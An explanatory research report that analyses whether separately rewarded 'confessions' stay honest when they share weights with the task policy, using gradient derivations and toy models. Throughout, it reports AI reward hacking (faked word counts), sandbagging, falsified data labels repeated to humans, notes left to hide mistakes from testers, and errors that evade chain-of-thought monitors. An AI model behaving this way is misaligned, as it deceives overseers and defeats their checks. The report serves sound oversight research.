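# Whether Separate Rewards for Self-Reports Decouple Them from a Policy That Shares Their Weights

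## What is a separately rewarded self-report, and what is it meant to guarantee?

In AI safety research, a self-report is a statement that an AI model makes about its own conduct, aims or dispositions, such as that it followed the user's instructions or guessed at a figure. Developers would like to rely on self-reports because a model may have information about how it arrived at an answer that a reader of the answer lacks. But the training that shapes a model's answers also shapes its self-reports, and that training often rewards the model for looking good. One proposed remedy is to give the report a separate reward that depends only on whether the report is honest. OpenAI published a version of this method, called confessions, in 2025. The same network still writes both the answer and the report, so it is an open question whether the report stays accurate when training changes the rest of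 what the network does.

### Weights, policies and rewards

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, the function assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing outputs a policy and write it π_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y from the input x. Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product with one factor per token:

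π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the reward. The scorer may be a program that runs tests or another language model, in which case it is usual to speak of a judge. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In its simplest form, the policy gradient, the change is

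Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

Here R is the reward, b is a baseline (typically the average reward of several answers to the same prompt) and η is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of y fastest. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 when the average is 0.6. The bracket is then +0.3, and the update makes every token of that answer somewhat more likely in its context. If the answer had scored 0.3, the bracket would be −0.3 and the update would make the same tokens less likely. Companies use more elaborate versions, but most keep this basic update rule.

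The formula doesn't account for why an answer scored well. If a false claim fooled the judge, the update makes that claim more likely, just as it would a correct proof. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives two examples from the company's own research. Some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, and models can become overly agreeable when the signal from users' preferences is too strong. An update that makes one sentence more likely also changes weights that the model uses for a great many other sentences.

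### Two ways to attach a reporter

In this report, the actor is the model when it produces the answer or action that the task reward scores, and the reporter is the model, or the part of it, that produces the self-report.

The reporter could be a report head in the literal sense, a second final layer on the actor's network. The network turns its input into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and its usual final layer converts the last of these, h, into token probabilities. The second layer takes the same h and computes, for instance, the probability that the answer broke an instruction, as σ(w·h + v), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the reporter uses the weights w and v, but it shares all the earlier layers with the actor. An engineer can stop the report's training signal at the head, so that training the reporter doesn't change the actor.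 But task training can still change how the network computes h, and therefore what the head outputs, even if w and v stay fixed.

To produce a confession, the same model receives a further instruction after its answer and continues writing. It uses the same weights for both, including the final layer, with no extra layer. The model acts as a reporter only because of the text that precedes the report. People loosely call this a "head", but the term fits poorly because a second text output shares strictly more with the actor than a literal head does.

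### How a confession works

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to produce confessions. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The user sends a request and the model answers. The usual scorers rate the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and whatever else the developer cares about.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer's side of the conversation, asks the model for a report on the answer it has just given.
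3. The model writes the report in three parts. It lists all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied. It analyses whether the answer satisfied each of them. Finally it lists uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report alone, on how complete the list of objectives is, how accurate the analysis of compliance is, and how well the report covers the uncertainties.
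5. The training algorithm applies that score to the report only. The score never enters the reward for the answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up on OpenAI's alignment blog, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the report as having two fields. The content is the same, but they include each objective's verdict in the list of objectives.

The judge in step 4 has to rely on the evidence in the report and whatever it can check for itself, because it isn't given the right answer. For many real tasks, nobody has a label showing whether the model broke a rule, and OpenAI points out that a developer who had one could simply penalise the violation.

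In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter in the voice of a famous chef who tries a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers, the model wrote that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, as if it had counted. (The published letter is a translation, so its English word counts can't be used to check the labels.) The judge for this task was a weaker model that was bad at counting, and the labels were a way to get a high score from it. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task. When the model was then asked for a report, its confession marked the objective of describing the sport as fully met and cited the relevant sentences.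 It marked the word-count objective as failed and explained that the answer had labelled its sentences with counts they did not meet. In the experiment behind this example, OpenAI found that confessions grew more accurate while hacking of the main task increased.

A confession is a fairly narrow kind of self-report. It covers the model's last answer and the rules that applied to it, but not what the model would do in other situations or what its general goals are. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer its developers' questions honestly in a confession but leave out whatever they did not think to ask about.

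Judging by OpenAI's own documents, confession training also still seems to be a research method, although the company could be using it without announcing it. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could add confession training to all of its production training environments, and said they were looking forward to tests at larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model the company released in September, lists confessions and activation monitoring (reading a model's internal numbers directly) as possible ways to keep future models open to oversight. The card's description of Astra's training covers reinforcement learning on reasoning and a large set of worked examples of the company's rules for model behaviour, but does not mention confessions.

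One reason to keep self-reports available is that monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI has relied on heavily, have become less dependable with Astra. In one test, OpenAI told its models to get questions wrong on purpose and hide it. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

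### What the separate reward secures

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to report its faults and sometimes a reason to hide them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* compares this to punishing a person for cheating, who may learn to be more careful about getting caught instead of learning to be honest. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions during training for its later iterations on how to hide mistakes or odd behaviour from testers. When the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In response to some of the follow-up questions, it repeated the false claims to a human or withheld corrections.

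Suppose, using invented numbers, that the version of the chef's letter with fake word counts earns 0.9 from the task judge. If a single judge reads the answer and the report together and deducts 0.6 for any violation the report admits, the model earns 0.3 for admitting the fake counts and 0.9 for denying them, so training favours denial. If the two outputs are scored separately, the letter earns 0.9 whatever the report contains, and the report earns, say, 1.0 for an accurate admission and 0.2 for a denial that the judge recognises as false. The model now earns more by admitting the fake counts. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and still keep the reward for the original misbehaviour.

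That last part is deliberate, and it means that confession training gives the model no reason to behave better. OpenAI says plainly that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

The guarantee is therefore only that an admission cannot lower the score of the answer it refers to. A lie may still leave the report's score intact. In the invented example, the false denial scored 0.2 because the judge could recognise it as false. With a judge that accepts any confident report, the denial would also earn 1.0, and the separate reward would remove a reason to lie without giving the model a reason to be truthful. Whether OpenAI's judges are good enough, and whether they need to be, is a separate question that depends on how much easier it is to tell the truth than to make up a convincing story.

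There is a second gap, which a reward rule can't close. OpenAI wants confessions for monitoring, both in training and after release, and a developer who reads a thousand admissions of faked word counts will presumably repair the judge or retrain the model. So an admission may affect the model's future even though it doesn't affect the reward for that answer. This would matter only if the model considered such effects, which is plausible because OpenAI's monitors already find Astra reasoning, in some of its chains of thought, about how its developers will grade or monitor it.

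### Separate rewards, separate credit, separate weights

People tend to confuse three kinds of separation when they hear that "the confession has its own reward" and picture two systems that cannot affect each other.

Keeping the rewards separate means controlling what each judge reads and what each score counts towards. The report is scored by checking it against the answer it describes, and that score does not affect the task reward. The task judge must not see the report. Mistakes can happen even though this seems simple to arrange, and OpenAI has made a very similar one. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI's graders accidentally scored chains of thought, although the company's policy was not to apply reward to them.

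Separate credit concerns which tokens each score makes more or less likely. By default, reinforcement learning gives an action credit for any reward that arrives later. The answer comes before the report, so without a rule against it, a high score for the report would also make the answer's tokens more likely, and the model would drift towards answers that are easy to report on. Barak and colleagues argue that the more flagrant and intentional a piece of misconduct is, the easier it should be to confess convincingly, so this leak of credit from the report to the answer could in principle favour flagrant misconduct. A leak the other way, from the task score to the report's tokens, matters less if the task judge never sees the report. The task score is then the same whichever report the model writes, so its effects on the report's tokens cancel out over many samples and add only noise. The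 leak becomes serious when the task judge does see the report, because certain wordings can then earn task reward.

Separate weights would mean that the reporter and the actor use different parameters: two networks, or one network with a small trainable add-on for reporting. Confessions have separate rewards and separate credit, and they deliberately do without separate weights. The whole update, in its simplest form, looks like this:

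Δθ = η · (R_A − b_A) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | x) + η · (R_C − b_C) · ∇_θ log π_θ(c | x, a, s)

The answer is a, the system message that asks for the report is s, and the confession is c. Each output has its own reward and baseline, and each reward multiplies only the gradient of the output it scored. The rewards and credit are as separate as they can be, but both terms update the same θ. Spillover, a change in one output caused by training on the other, is therefore still possible in both directions.

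Barak and colleagues present the shared weights as an advantage. A model that reports on its own answer can draw on the activations it had while writing that answer, including reasoning it never put into words. It does this through attention, the mechanism by which a network uses information from earlier text. An outside monitor that reads the chain of thought has access only to the words. Barak and colleagues describe this only as a potential benefit, and they had not yet tested it. They proposed to compare how accurately a model confesses on its own transcripts and on transcripts from a different model. If the accuracy were the same, the main argument for sharing weights would be much weaker.

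### Tracking and distortion

Suppose further training changes the model's values, meaning the dispositions that guide its choices across many tasks, as measured by what it does. Its reports will probably change too. Whether that is a problem depends on the kind of change.

Tracking is a change in the report that correctly reflects a change in the actor. For example, a model might count its words honestly early in training and correctly report that its answer met the word limits. If it later learns to fake the counts and reports that its answer failed to meet the limits, the report has changed but is just as accurate, as its developers want.

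Distortion is a change in the report that makes it less accurate about the actor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the newsletter writer thezvi on a later OpenAI system card, includes something close to an example. According to the card's summary, the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on their work. The example is imperfect because it compares different models instead of one model before and after a period of training. It also concerns ordinary reports to users, and the summary mentions no honesty reward.

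A report can also become inaccurate without changing. If the model starts to fake its word counts but keeps reporting that it complied, the same report becomes false. Full independence from the actor would therefore be a defect, because a report that never changed when the model's values changed would be useless as a warning. Developers need the report to depend on what the actor does and not on anything else that training alters, such as a growing tendency to present its work in a good light. After any shift in values, they need to check whether the report is still accurate. The separate reward does not guarantee this by itself, because every update to the answers also changes the weights that produce the report.

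## How can training on the task alone change what the report says?

The argument that shared weights can carry an effect from the task to the report has four premises.

1. The same weights θ produce the answer and the report.
2. Task training that changes the model's values also changes θ.
3. The probability of each possible report depends on θ, including the directions in which task training moves it.
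4. A separate reward for the report adds a term to the update, but it does not by itself cancel the task term.

Training on the task can therefore change the report, even if the task judge never reads it and the task score is never applied to the report's words.

Premise 1 holds for a confession by construction, and premise 4 follows from the update rule, which adds the two terms. OpenAI describes confessions as "separating the objectives entirely", which is true of the rewards but not of the weights.

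Premise 2 is only partly mathematical. For a given prompt, the model's output probabilities are a function of θ, so the model's behavior can't change unless θ does. Whether task training changes a model's values, and not just its skill at the task, is an empirical question. Narrow training can change values, as in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a small range of bad examples may behave harmfully on many unrelated tasks. Studying this effect, OpenAI found a pattern of activations that the narrow training had strengthened, and could make the model more or less aligned by adjusting the pattern directly. But those bad examples were a special case, and it remains unclear how often ordinary task rewards have a similar effect.

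Most of the uncertainty is in premise 3. The report's probability depends on θ, but a large model has billions of weights, and a task update might change them in ways that don't affect any report. The four premises would also hold if we replaced the report with arithmetic, yet a model doesn't usually forget how to add while it learns to write letters. So the argument shows that task training isn't guaranteed to leave reports unchanged, but not that it will make them worse or even change them much.

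### How far one update moves a report

Let c be one particular report, such as an admission that the chef's letter missed its word counts. Its log-probability is

ℓ(θ) = log π_θ(c | x, a, s)

where x, a and s are again the request, the answer and the system message. A task step moves the weights by ηg, where g is the direction that raises the task reward. For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives

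ℓ(θ + ηg) = ℓ(θ) + η · ⟨g, ∇ℓ(θ)⟩ + O(η²)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. The last term is a remainder that shrinks with the square of the step size, so for small steps the report's log-probability changes by approximately η times the gradient overlap, ⟨g, ∇ℓ⟩. A positive overlap makes the report more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

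The overlap is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles (orthogonal). For every possible report to keep its probability, g would have to be orthogonal to every report's gradient. Since the probabilities of all the reports add up to one, any probability an admission loses goes to other reports, such as a denial.

The direction g comes from the answers that the model sampled in training. If a′ is one of those answers and x′ is its prompt, the change in the report is roughly

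Δℓ ≈ η · average of (R_A − b_A) · ⟨∇ log π_θ(a′ | x′), ∇ℓ⟩

The training prompt x′ can differ from the prompt x that the report concerns, so training on coding tasks could change the report on a letter.

If the baseline b_A is the average score for the prompt, the differences R_A − b_A cancel out over the samples, so an overlap that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no net effect. The report changes only if high-scoring answers overlap with it differently from low-scoring ones. Suppose the letters with fake word counts score best. Training then makes fake counts more likely, and the report shifts in whatever direction that change in the weights pushes it. The effect on the report therefore depends more on the trait that the reward selects for than on how much the model's answers and reports have in common overall.

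Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the same quantity into factors. They consider supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given text, and ask how one update on an example u changes the model's predictions on another input o. For a single token, the answer is

Δ log π(· | o) = −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u) + O(η²)

G(u) is the gap between the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens and the target probabilities, and it drives the update. K(o, u), the empirical neural tangent kernel, holds the inner products between the gradients of the model's raw token scores on the two inputs. It measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs, and the larger it is, the more an update on u tends to affect o. A(o) converts changes in the raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. For longer texts, the effects of all the tokens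 in u add up.

To apply this to a confession, let u be a task prompt with its answer, and let o be the point where the model starts writing the report. The gradient overlap is then the product of the three factors, with its minus sign. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the version for reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own answers and the reward multiplies the gap term. A separate honesty reward adds examples with their own gap terms, but neither that reward nor hiding the report from the task judge sets the kernel between answers and reports to zero.

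### A model with two weights

Suppose a model with only two weights has committed a fault and can either admit or deny it. If p is the probability of admitting it, the log-odds of admission are log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the gradient of the log-odds is (0.6, 0.8), the task gradient is (−1, 0), both gradients stay constant, and the step size is 0.1. The inner product of the gradients is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6, so each task step lowers the log-odds by 0.06.

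| Task steps | Log-odds of admission | Probability of admission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.34 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| 50 | −0.06 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −3.06 | 0.04 |

After 50 steps the model reports the fault about half the time, although no reward has been applied to the report. The fault is still present in every case, so the change in reporting is entirely distortion.

The log-odds fall at a constant rate, so the probability falls slowly at first and faster as it approaches 0.5. The first step lowers it from 0.950 to 0.947, a change that few evaluations would detect, while a step near 0.5 lowers it by about 1.5 percentage points. A developer who tested the reports after five or ten steps might well conclude that they were stable.

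The result depends on the angle between the gradients. With a task gradient of the same length, (0.8, −0.6), the inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 and the reports don't change. With (1, 0), the same 50 steps would raise the probability of admission to more than 0.99. The example leaves out the report's own reward, which would raise the probability of admission again.

### Overlap in real models

Training on a task can change behaviour that the training data did not target. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after fewer than 100 steps of training on ordinary instructions. These experiments measured refusals rather than self-reports. A random update would barely overlap with the directions that honest reporting depends on if those directions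 are few compared with the number of weights. In a space with n dimensions, a random direction has only about d/n of its squared length inside any fixed set of d dimensions, so if honest reporting depended on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, that share would be about a millionth. The paper proves a version of this for safety behaviour in general, but argues that it offers false reassurance because real updates are not random.

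Tomihari's measurements support the same conclusion. They compare the features of unrelated samples, where features are the last list of internal numbers before a model's final layer. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two samples' features, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space should give values near 0, but the average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, respectively.

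One of the kernel's two parts is feature similarity. Tomihari shows that if the features of any two contexts have a non-negative inner product, this part of the update on a rewarded answer boosts the token that the answer contained more than any other token, in every context. If high-scoring answers contain "successfully" more often than low-scoring ones, this part of the update should also favour "successfully" in the report. This is an extrapolation, because the samples in the experiment were not pairs of answers and confessions. The other part of the kernel, which depends on how the earlier layers respond to training, could strengthen or counteract the effect.

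Ren and Sutherland tracked how such side effects build up during training. In a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits, training on pictures of a 4 also changes the predictions for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike. They then fine-tuned language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and measured, every 25 updates, the probability the models assigned to other responses. Rephrasings of the training answers, and even random English sentences, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, though the models had never trained on them. The probability of answering one training question with the correct answer to another kept rising, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations. But most of these responses competed with the training answer to the same prompt, so some of the later decline happened because that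 answer took up more of the available probability. A report follows its own prompt, so it doesn't compete with the task answer in this way.

The overlap can also be tiny. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. One step on a single pair had a negligible effect on unrelated responses. When the update used a whole batch of pairs, the gradient from one pair affected responses in other pairs that were related in meaning, which the paper calls semantic spillover. A confession is closely related in meaning to the answer it describes, so there is reason to expect more overlap between them than between two random texts.

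In some cases the side effects outweigh a direct reward. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) took a set of maths questions and, starting from the same weights for each one, sampled eight answers, made a single reinforcement learning update on them, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correct answers to a significant share of the questions became less likely, even though the update had rewarded them. The update had also penalised wrong answers that shared much of the same reasoning and had similar internal features. Without the penalties, the correct answers gained much more on many questions.

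A report could suffer in the same way if the task judge marks down answers that concede "I could not meet this requirement". The penalty may spread to the same words in a confession, where they would be true and useful. But in these experiments, some correct answers gained more with penalties than without them, and removing all penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%.

### Orthogonality may not last

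Even if the overlap were zero at the start of training, it could grow, because the gradients change as the weights move. Springer and colleagues expand the path of the weights to second order. If g now stands for the gradient of a loss that training reduces, and t for the training time, then

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g) g + O(t³)

The first term describes a straight line, and the second describes how the path bends, because ∇g is the rate at which the gradient changes from place to place. So a path that starts at right angles to the directions that honest reports depend on can still curve into them.

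Springer and colleagues say this happens when the behaviour depends strongly on a small number of directions, the training gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to them, and curvature bends the training path towards them. Early in training, displacement along these directions then grows at least in proportion to t², where t is the amount of training. Damage grows with the square of the displacement, and so with t⁴, which means that doubling the training multiplies the damage by sixteen. They measure damage as the loss of log-probability on ideal responses, and assume that the model initially gives those responses perfectly. Honest reports would count as ideal responses under this definition, but their experiments concern answers to harmful requests.

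The theorem is conditional, and the evidence for its most important condition is thin. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and calculated how much of each change in the weights lay along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from those that did not, with one exception. When they trained only a small set of added weights, using a method called LoRA, the score no longer predicted harm clearly. The score measures the total change in the weights after training, so it can't show whether training curved toward the sensitive directions or moved along them from the beginning. They did not measure the curving itself because that takes too much computation. The loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable", as they call it, only where the curvature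 condition holds, and nobody has established that it holds for self-reports.

Removing the overlap once, at the start of training, seems to solve the problem only for the first steps. To keep task updates from affecting the report, a developer would have to recalculate the sensitive directions as the model changes.

### Three routes from task training to the report

The derivation so far concerned the report on one fixed answer. In reality, task training also changes which answers the model gives. Let q(a) be the probability that the model admits a fault after giving the answer a. The overall rate of admission for a request is then

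P(admission | x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · q(a)

Task training can change q(a) by changing the weights that turn activations into a report, or by changing the activations those weights take as input. It can also change π(a | x), the mix of behavior to report on.

Task training most obviously affects a confession through the weights, since a task update directly changes the layers that produce it, including the final layer. In Tomihari's reinforcement learning experiments, the final layer finished changing earlier in training than any other group of weights. A literal report head has its own final layer, so task updates don't change that layer. Freezing the reporter's own weights completely blocks this effect, but a confession has no separate weights to freeze.

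Task training can change the output of a frozen report head by changing the activations h that the head takes as input. If the activations change by Δh, the log-odds w·h + v that the head computes change by w·Δh. For example, suppose the head uses a single activation, with w = 3 and v = 0. If the activation is 1.0 when the model has made up a figure, the head reports a fault with probability 0.95. If task training changes how the network represents made-up figures, so that the activation is now 0.3 in the same situation, the probability falls to 0.71, and the head has become less accurate even though w and v are unchanged.

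Activations do move in this way during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses how the strength and direction of the training signal determine the drift of a network's hidden features. In the cases of emergent misalignment that OpenAI studied, narrow training strengthened a particular pattern of activations, so a frozen head that read this pattern would have given different output afterwards. That difference could have been tracking, because the model's behaviour had also changed. A design that prevents this effect also loses any advantage a reporter gains from reading the actor's activations.

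A change in conduct can alter the overall rate of admission even if q(a) stays the same for every answer. If the model commits fewer faults, it has fewer to admit, and the decline in admissions is tracking. The case is harder when the kind of fault changes. Barak and colleagues found that models are less likely to confess honestly when they broke a rule out of genuine confusion than when they did it intentionally. Confession training also made full admissions more common on most of their tests but seemed to make them rarer on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In most of those cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

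Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reporter admits 95% of deliberate shortcuts and 60% of confused mistakes. If 80% of the model's faults are deliberate, the reporter admits 88% of all faults (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60). If task training removes most of the shortcuts, so that only 20% of the remaining faults are deliberate, the overall figure falls to 67%. The reporter still admits each kind of fault at the same rate, and the actor has arguably improved, but a developer who looked only at the overall figure would think the reports had become less honest.

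The same effect can also make a reporter look better than it is. In OpenAI's experiment with the chef's letter, confessions became more accurate while the model learned to fake its word counts. Barak and colleagues attribute the improvement to honest admissions being easy to write and easy for the judge to check. The change in behavior may also have contributed, because a faked count is easier to confess than an honest miscount.

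The actor could also learn new tricks after the engineer freezes the reporter. The reporter's judgements may be inaccurate for these tricks, even if they were accurate for all the earlier ones, and training cannot correct them while the reporter's weights stay fixed.

### Report training also moves the actor

Spillover also runs from the report to the answer. A step that rewards a report c changes the log-probability of an answer a by η · (R_C − b_C) · ⟨∇ log π_θ(c | x, a, s), ∇ log π_θ(a | x)⟩. The same inner product determines how rewarding the answer would change the report, because inner products are symmetric. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, includes a theorem that one-step learning effects have this symmetry in general. Separate credit doesn't prevent this spillover, because training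 on the report's tokens still changes the weights that produce the answer.

When the task judge rewards misconduct, the symmetry means that training the report can also reduce the misconduct. In the two-weight example, suppose that (−1, 0) is the gradient of the log-probability of a letter with fake word counts. Each task step that makes such letters more likely lowers the log-odds of admission by 0.06. A step of the same size in the direction that favours admission, (0.6, 0.8), lowers the log-probability of the fake letter by 0.06. Because the weights are shared, learning to admit fake counts would, as a side effect, make the model less inclined to fake them.

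If the overlap were positive, learning to fake counts would also make the model more likely to admit faking them, which is good for oversight, but training it to admit this would also encourage it to fake more. To first order, a developer can't have task training make the model more likely to admit a given piece of rewarded misconduct and also have report training make it less likely to commit it.

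Both signs seem to occur. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a small model with rewards for task success alone. It came to admit its failures more often in half of the runs and less often in the other half. The total effect in each direction also depends on how many updates of each kind the model receives and how strong they are. If a developer trains on a million task answers and a thousand confessions, the task training would probably affect the reports far more than the report training affects the task, even though the inner product is the same both ways.

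## When is the report's own reward strong enough to keep it honest?

In the two-weight example, 50 steps of task training cut the probability of an honest admission from 0.95 to 0.49. That example left out the report's own reward, which pushes that probability up. Whether the reports stay honest depends on how strong this reward is and how many kinds of report it affects.

### Adding a report reward to the two-weight model

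Suppose an admission earns λ more report reward than a denial. The expected report reward is then λp plus a constant, where p is again the probability of admitting the fault. A change in the log-odds changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of the expected reward is λp(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of that vector with itself is 1. With a step size of 0.1, each report update therefore adds 0.1λp(1 − p) to the log-odds, while each task update still subtracts 0.06:

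change in log-odds per step = 0.1 · λ · p(1 − p) − 0.06

The product p(1 − p) has a maximum of 0.25, at p = 0.5. If λ is below 2.4, the report reward can't offset the task update at any value of p, so honesty still collapses, but more slowly than before. If λ is above 2.4, the two updates cancel at two values of p. Honesty settles at the upper value, but can't recover if it falls below the lower one.

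| λ | Honesty settles at | No recovery from below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (always collapses) |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With λ = 6, a model that starts at 0.95 becomes slightly less honest and settles at 0.89. At 0.95 there are few denials to correct, so the report reward adds only about 0.03 per step. The correction grows as denials become more common, until it matches the task update. Some dishonesty therefore remains for as long as the task training continues, and halving it requires roughly doubling λ.

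The lower threshold exists because reinforcement learning can only reward reports that the model writes. If a model admits its faults 1% of the time and the algorithm samples eight reports on each answer, about 92% of these groups of eight contain no admission for training to reinforce. A report reward added after a long period of task training may therefore have no effect, even though the same reward would have kept the model honest if it had been used from the start.

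Fine-tuning on written examples of honest reports avoids this problem because it raises the probability of an admission, p, whether or not the model would have produced one. In this example, each step adds 0.1μ(1 − p) to the log-odds of an admission, where μ is the weight on the examples, so the increase is largest when admissions are rarest. With μ = 6, p settles at 0.90 from any starting point.

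When λ = 6 and honesty has settled, each task step still raises the log-probability of a letter with fake word counts by 0.1, and the report update lowers it by only 0.036. The model therefore keeps learning to fake its counts, at 64% of the original speed, even though the honesty of its reports no longer changes.

### Questions that the reward doesn't cover

Suppose the developer also asks whether the model added the labels to mislead the judge, but doesn't reward the answer. Let the gradient of the log-odds of an honest reply to this question be (0.6, −0.075). Task training lowers these log-odds by the same 0.06 per step. The inner product with the gradient for the rewarded question is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.3, so the correction from the report's reward raises the log-odds of honesty on the unrewarded question by only 30% as much as on the rewarded one.

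Once the rewarded question has settled, the correction on it is 0.06 per step. The unrewarded question gets 0.018 and loses 0.06, a net loss of 0.042. If both start at 0.89, they develop like this:

| Further steps | Honesty on the rewarded question | Honesty on the unrewarded question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

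A developer who tested only the rewarded question would see no change at all.

A larger λ hardly helps the unrewarded question. If the developer raises λ from 6 to 60, honesty on the rewarded question climbs to 0.99, and the unrewarded question gets 30% of the extra correction during the climb. Honesty on the rewarded question settles when the correction is again exactly as large as the task update, 0.06 per step, and the unrewarded question then goes back to losing 0.042 per step. The tenfold increase in λ delays its decline by about 18 steps.

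The answer to the unrewarded question would stay honest if task training affected it less. If the task update lowered the log-odds of an honest answer by only 0.018 per step, 30% of the correction would be enough. The trained honesty therefore has to spread at least as widely as the pressure against it, which depends more on the report reward's coverage (the range of situations and questions where it applies and can detect an error) than on its size.

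Because the judge needs no labels, Barak and colleagues argue, a developer can apply confession training to ordinary training tasks instead of specially built traps, so the model doesn't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. But the judge scores only the three fixed parts of the report, and some of OpenAI's own measurements may reflect this limit. OpenAI has a set of tests for how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour, many of which concern whether a hint or a bias influenced the answer rather than whether the model broke a rule. On many of these tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though on some the confession helped. Barak and colleagues call this an initial attempt, and they found the weak results unsurprising because confessions are meant to report wrongdoing.

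### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

So far, λ has stood for a fixed difference in reward between an admission and a denial. In practice, a judge assigns the reward, and the judge can be wrong. OpenAI argues that fooling its confession judge is harder than telling the truth, not that it's impossible.

Barak and colleagues consider a model that, on a programming task, has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of hacking the scorer. Training favours hacking because it earns more reward. Suppose the model then has to confess, and a lie would fool the confession judge half the time. The model can instead show how it got around the tests, and honesty earns more reward if the judge accepts this account more than half the time. Barak and colleagues argue that this should usually be so, because a judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search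 a whole answer for everything that might be wrong.

The argument is sound for a model trained only on confessions. When the task reward updates the same weights, admissions must earn more than lies by a large enough margin. The effective weight of the report reward is λ times the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts admissions and lies. With λ = 6 and a judge that accepts 80% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, the effective weight is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. That is below the required 2.4, so honesty collapses even though an honest report earns more on average than a dishonest one. To keep the model honest, the judge would have to accept more than 90% of true admissions. A developer can also raise λ, but will see the need only if they know the margin is thin.

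Random mistakes by the judge do limited damage. A judge that reverses the correct verdict 20% of the time accepts 80% of admissions and 20% of lies, which gives an effective weight of 3.6, and honesty settles at 0.79 instead of 0.89. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of false report are much worse, because they can lead the judge to accept those reports more often than admissions.

### What OpenAI found

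OpenAI tested its confession-trained version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke scheming, hacking, broken instructions and invented facts. It reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4%, where a false negative means that the model fails to comply and then doesn't confess. As worded, this is a share of all runs, so the share of faults that go unreported would be higher. It would be 11% if the model broke the rules in 40% of runs, and 22% if it broke them in 20%. OpenAI says that confessions also work when the model answers without a chain of thought, and that most failures to confess come from real confusion.

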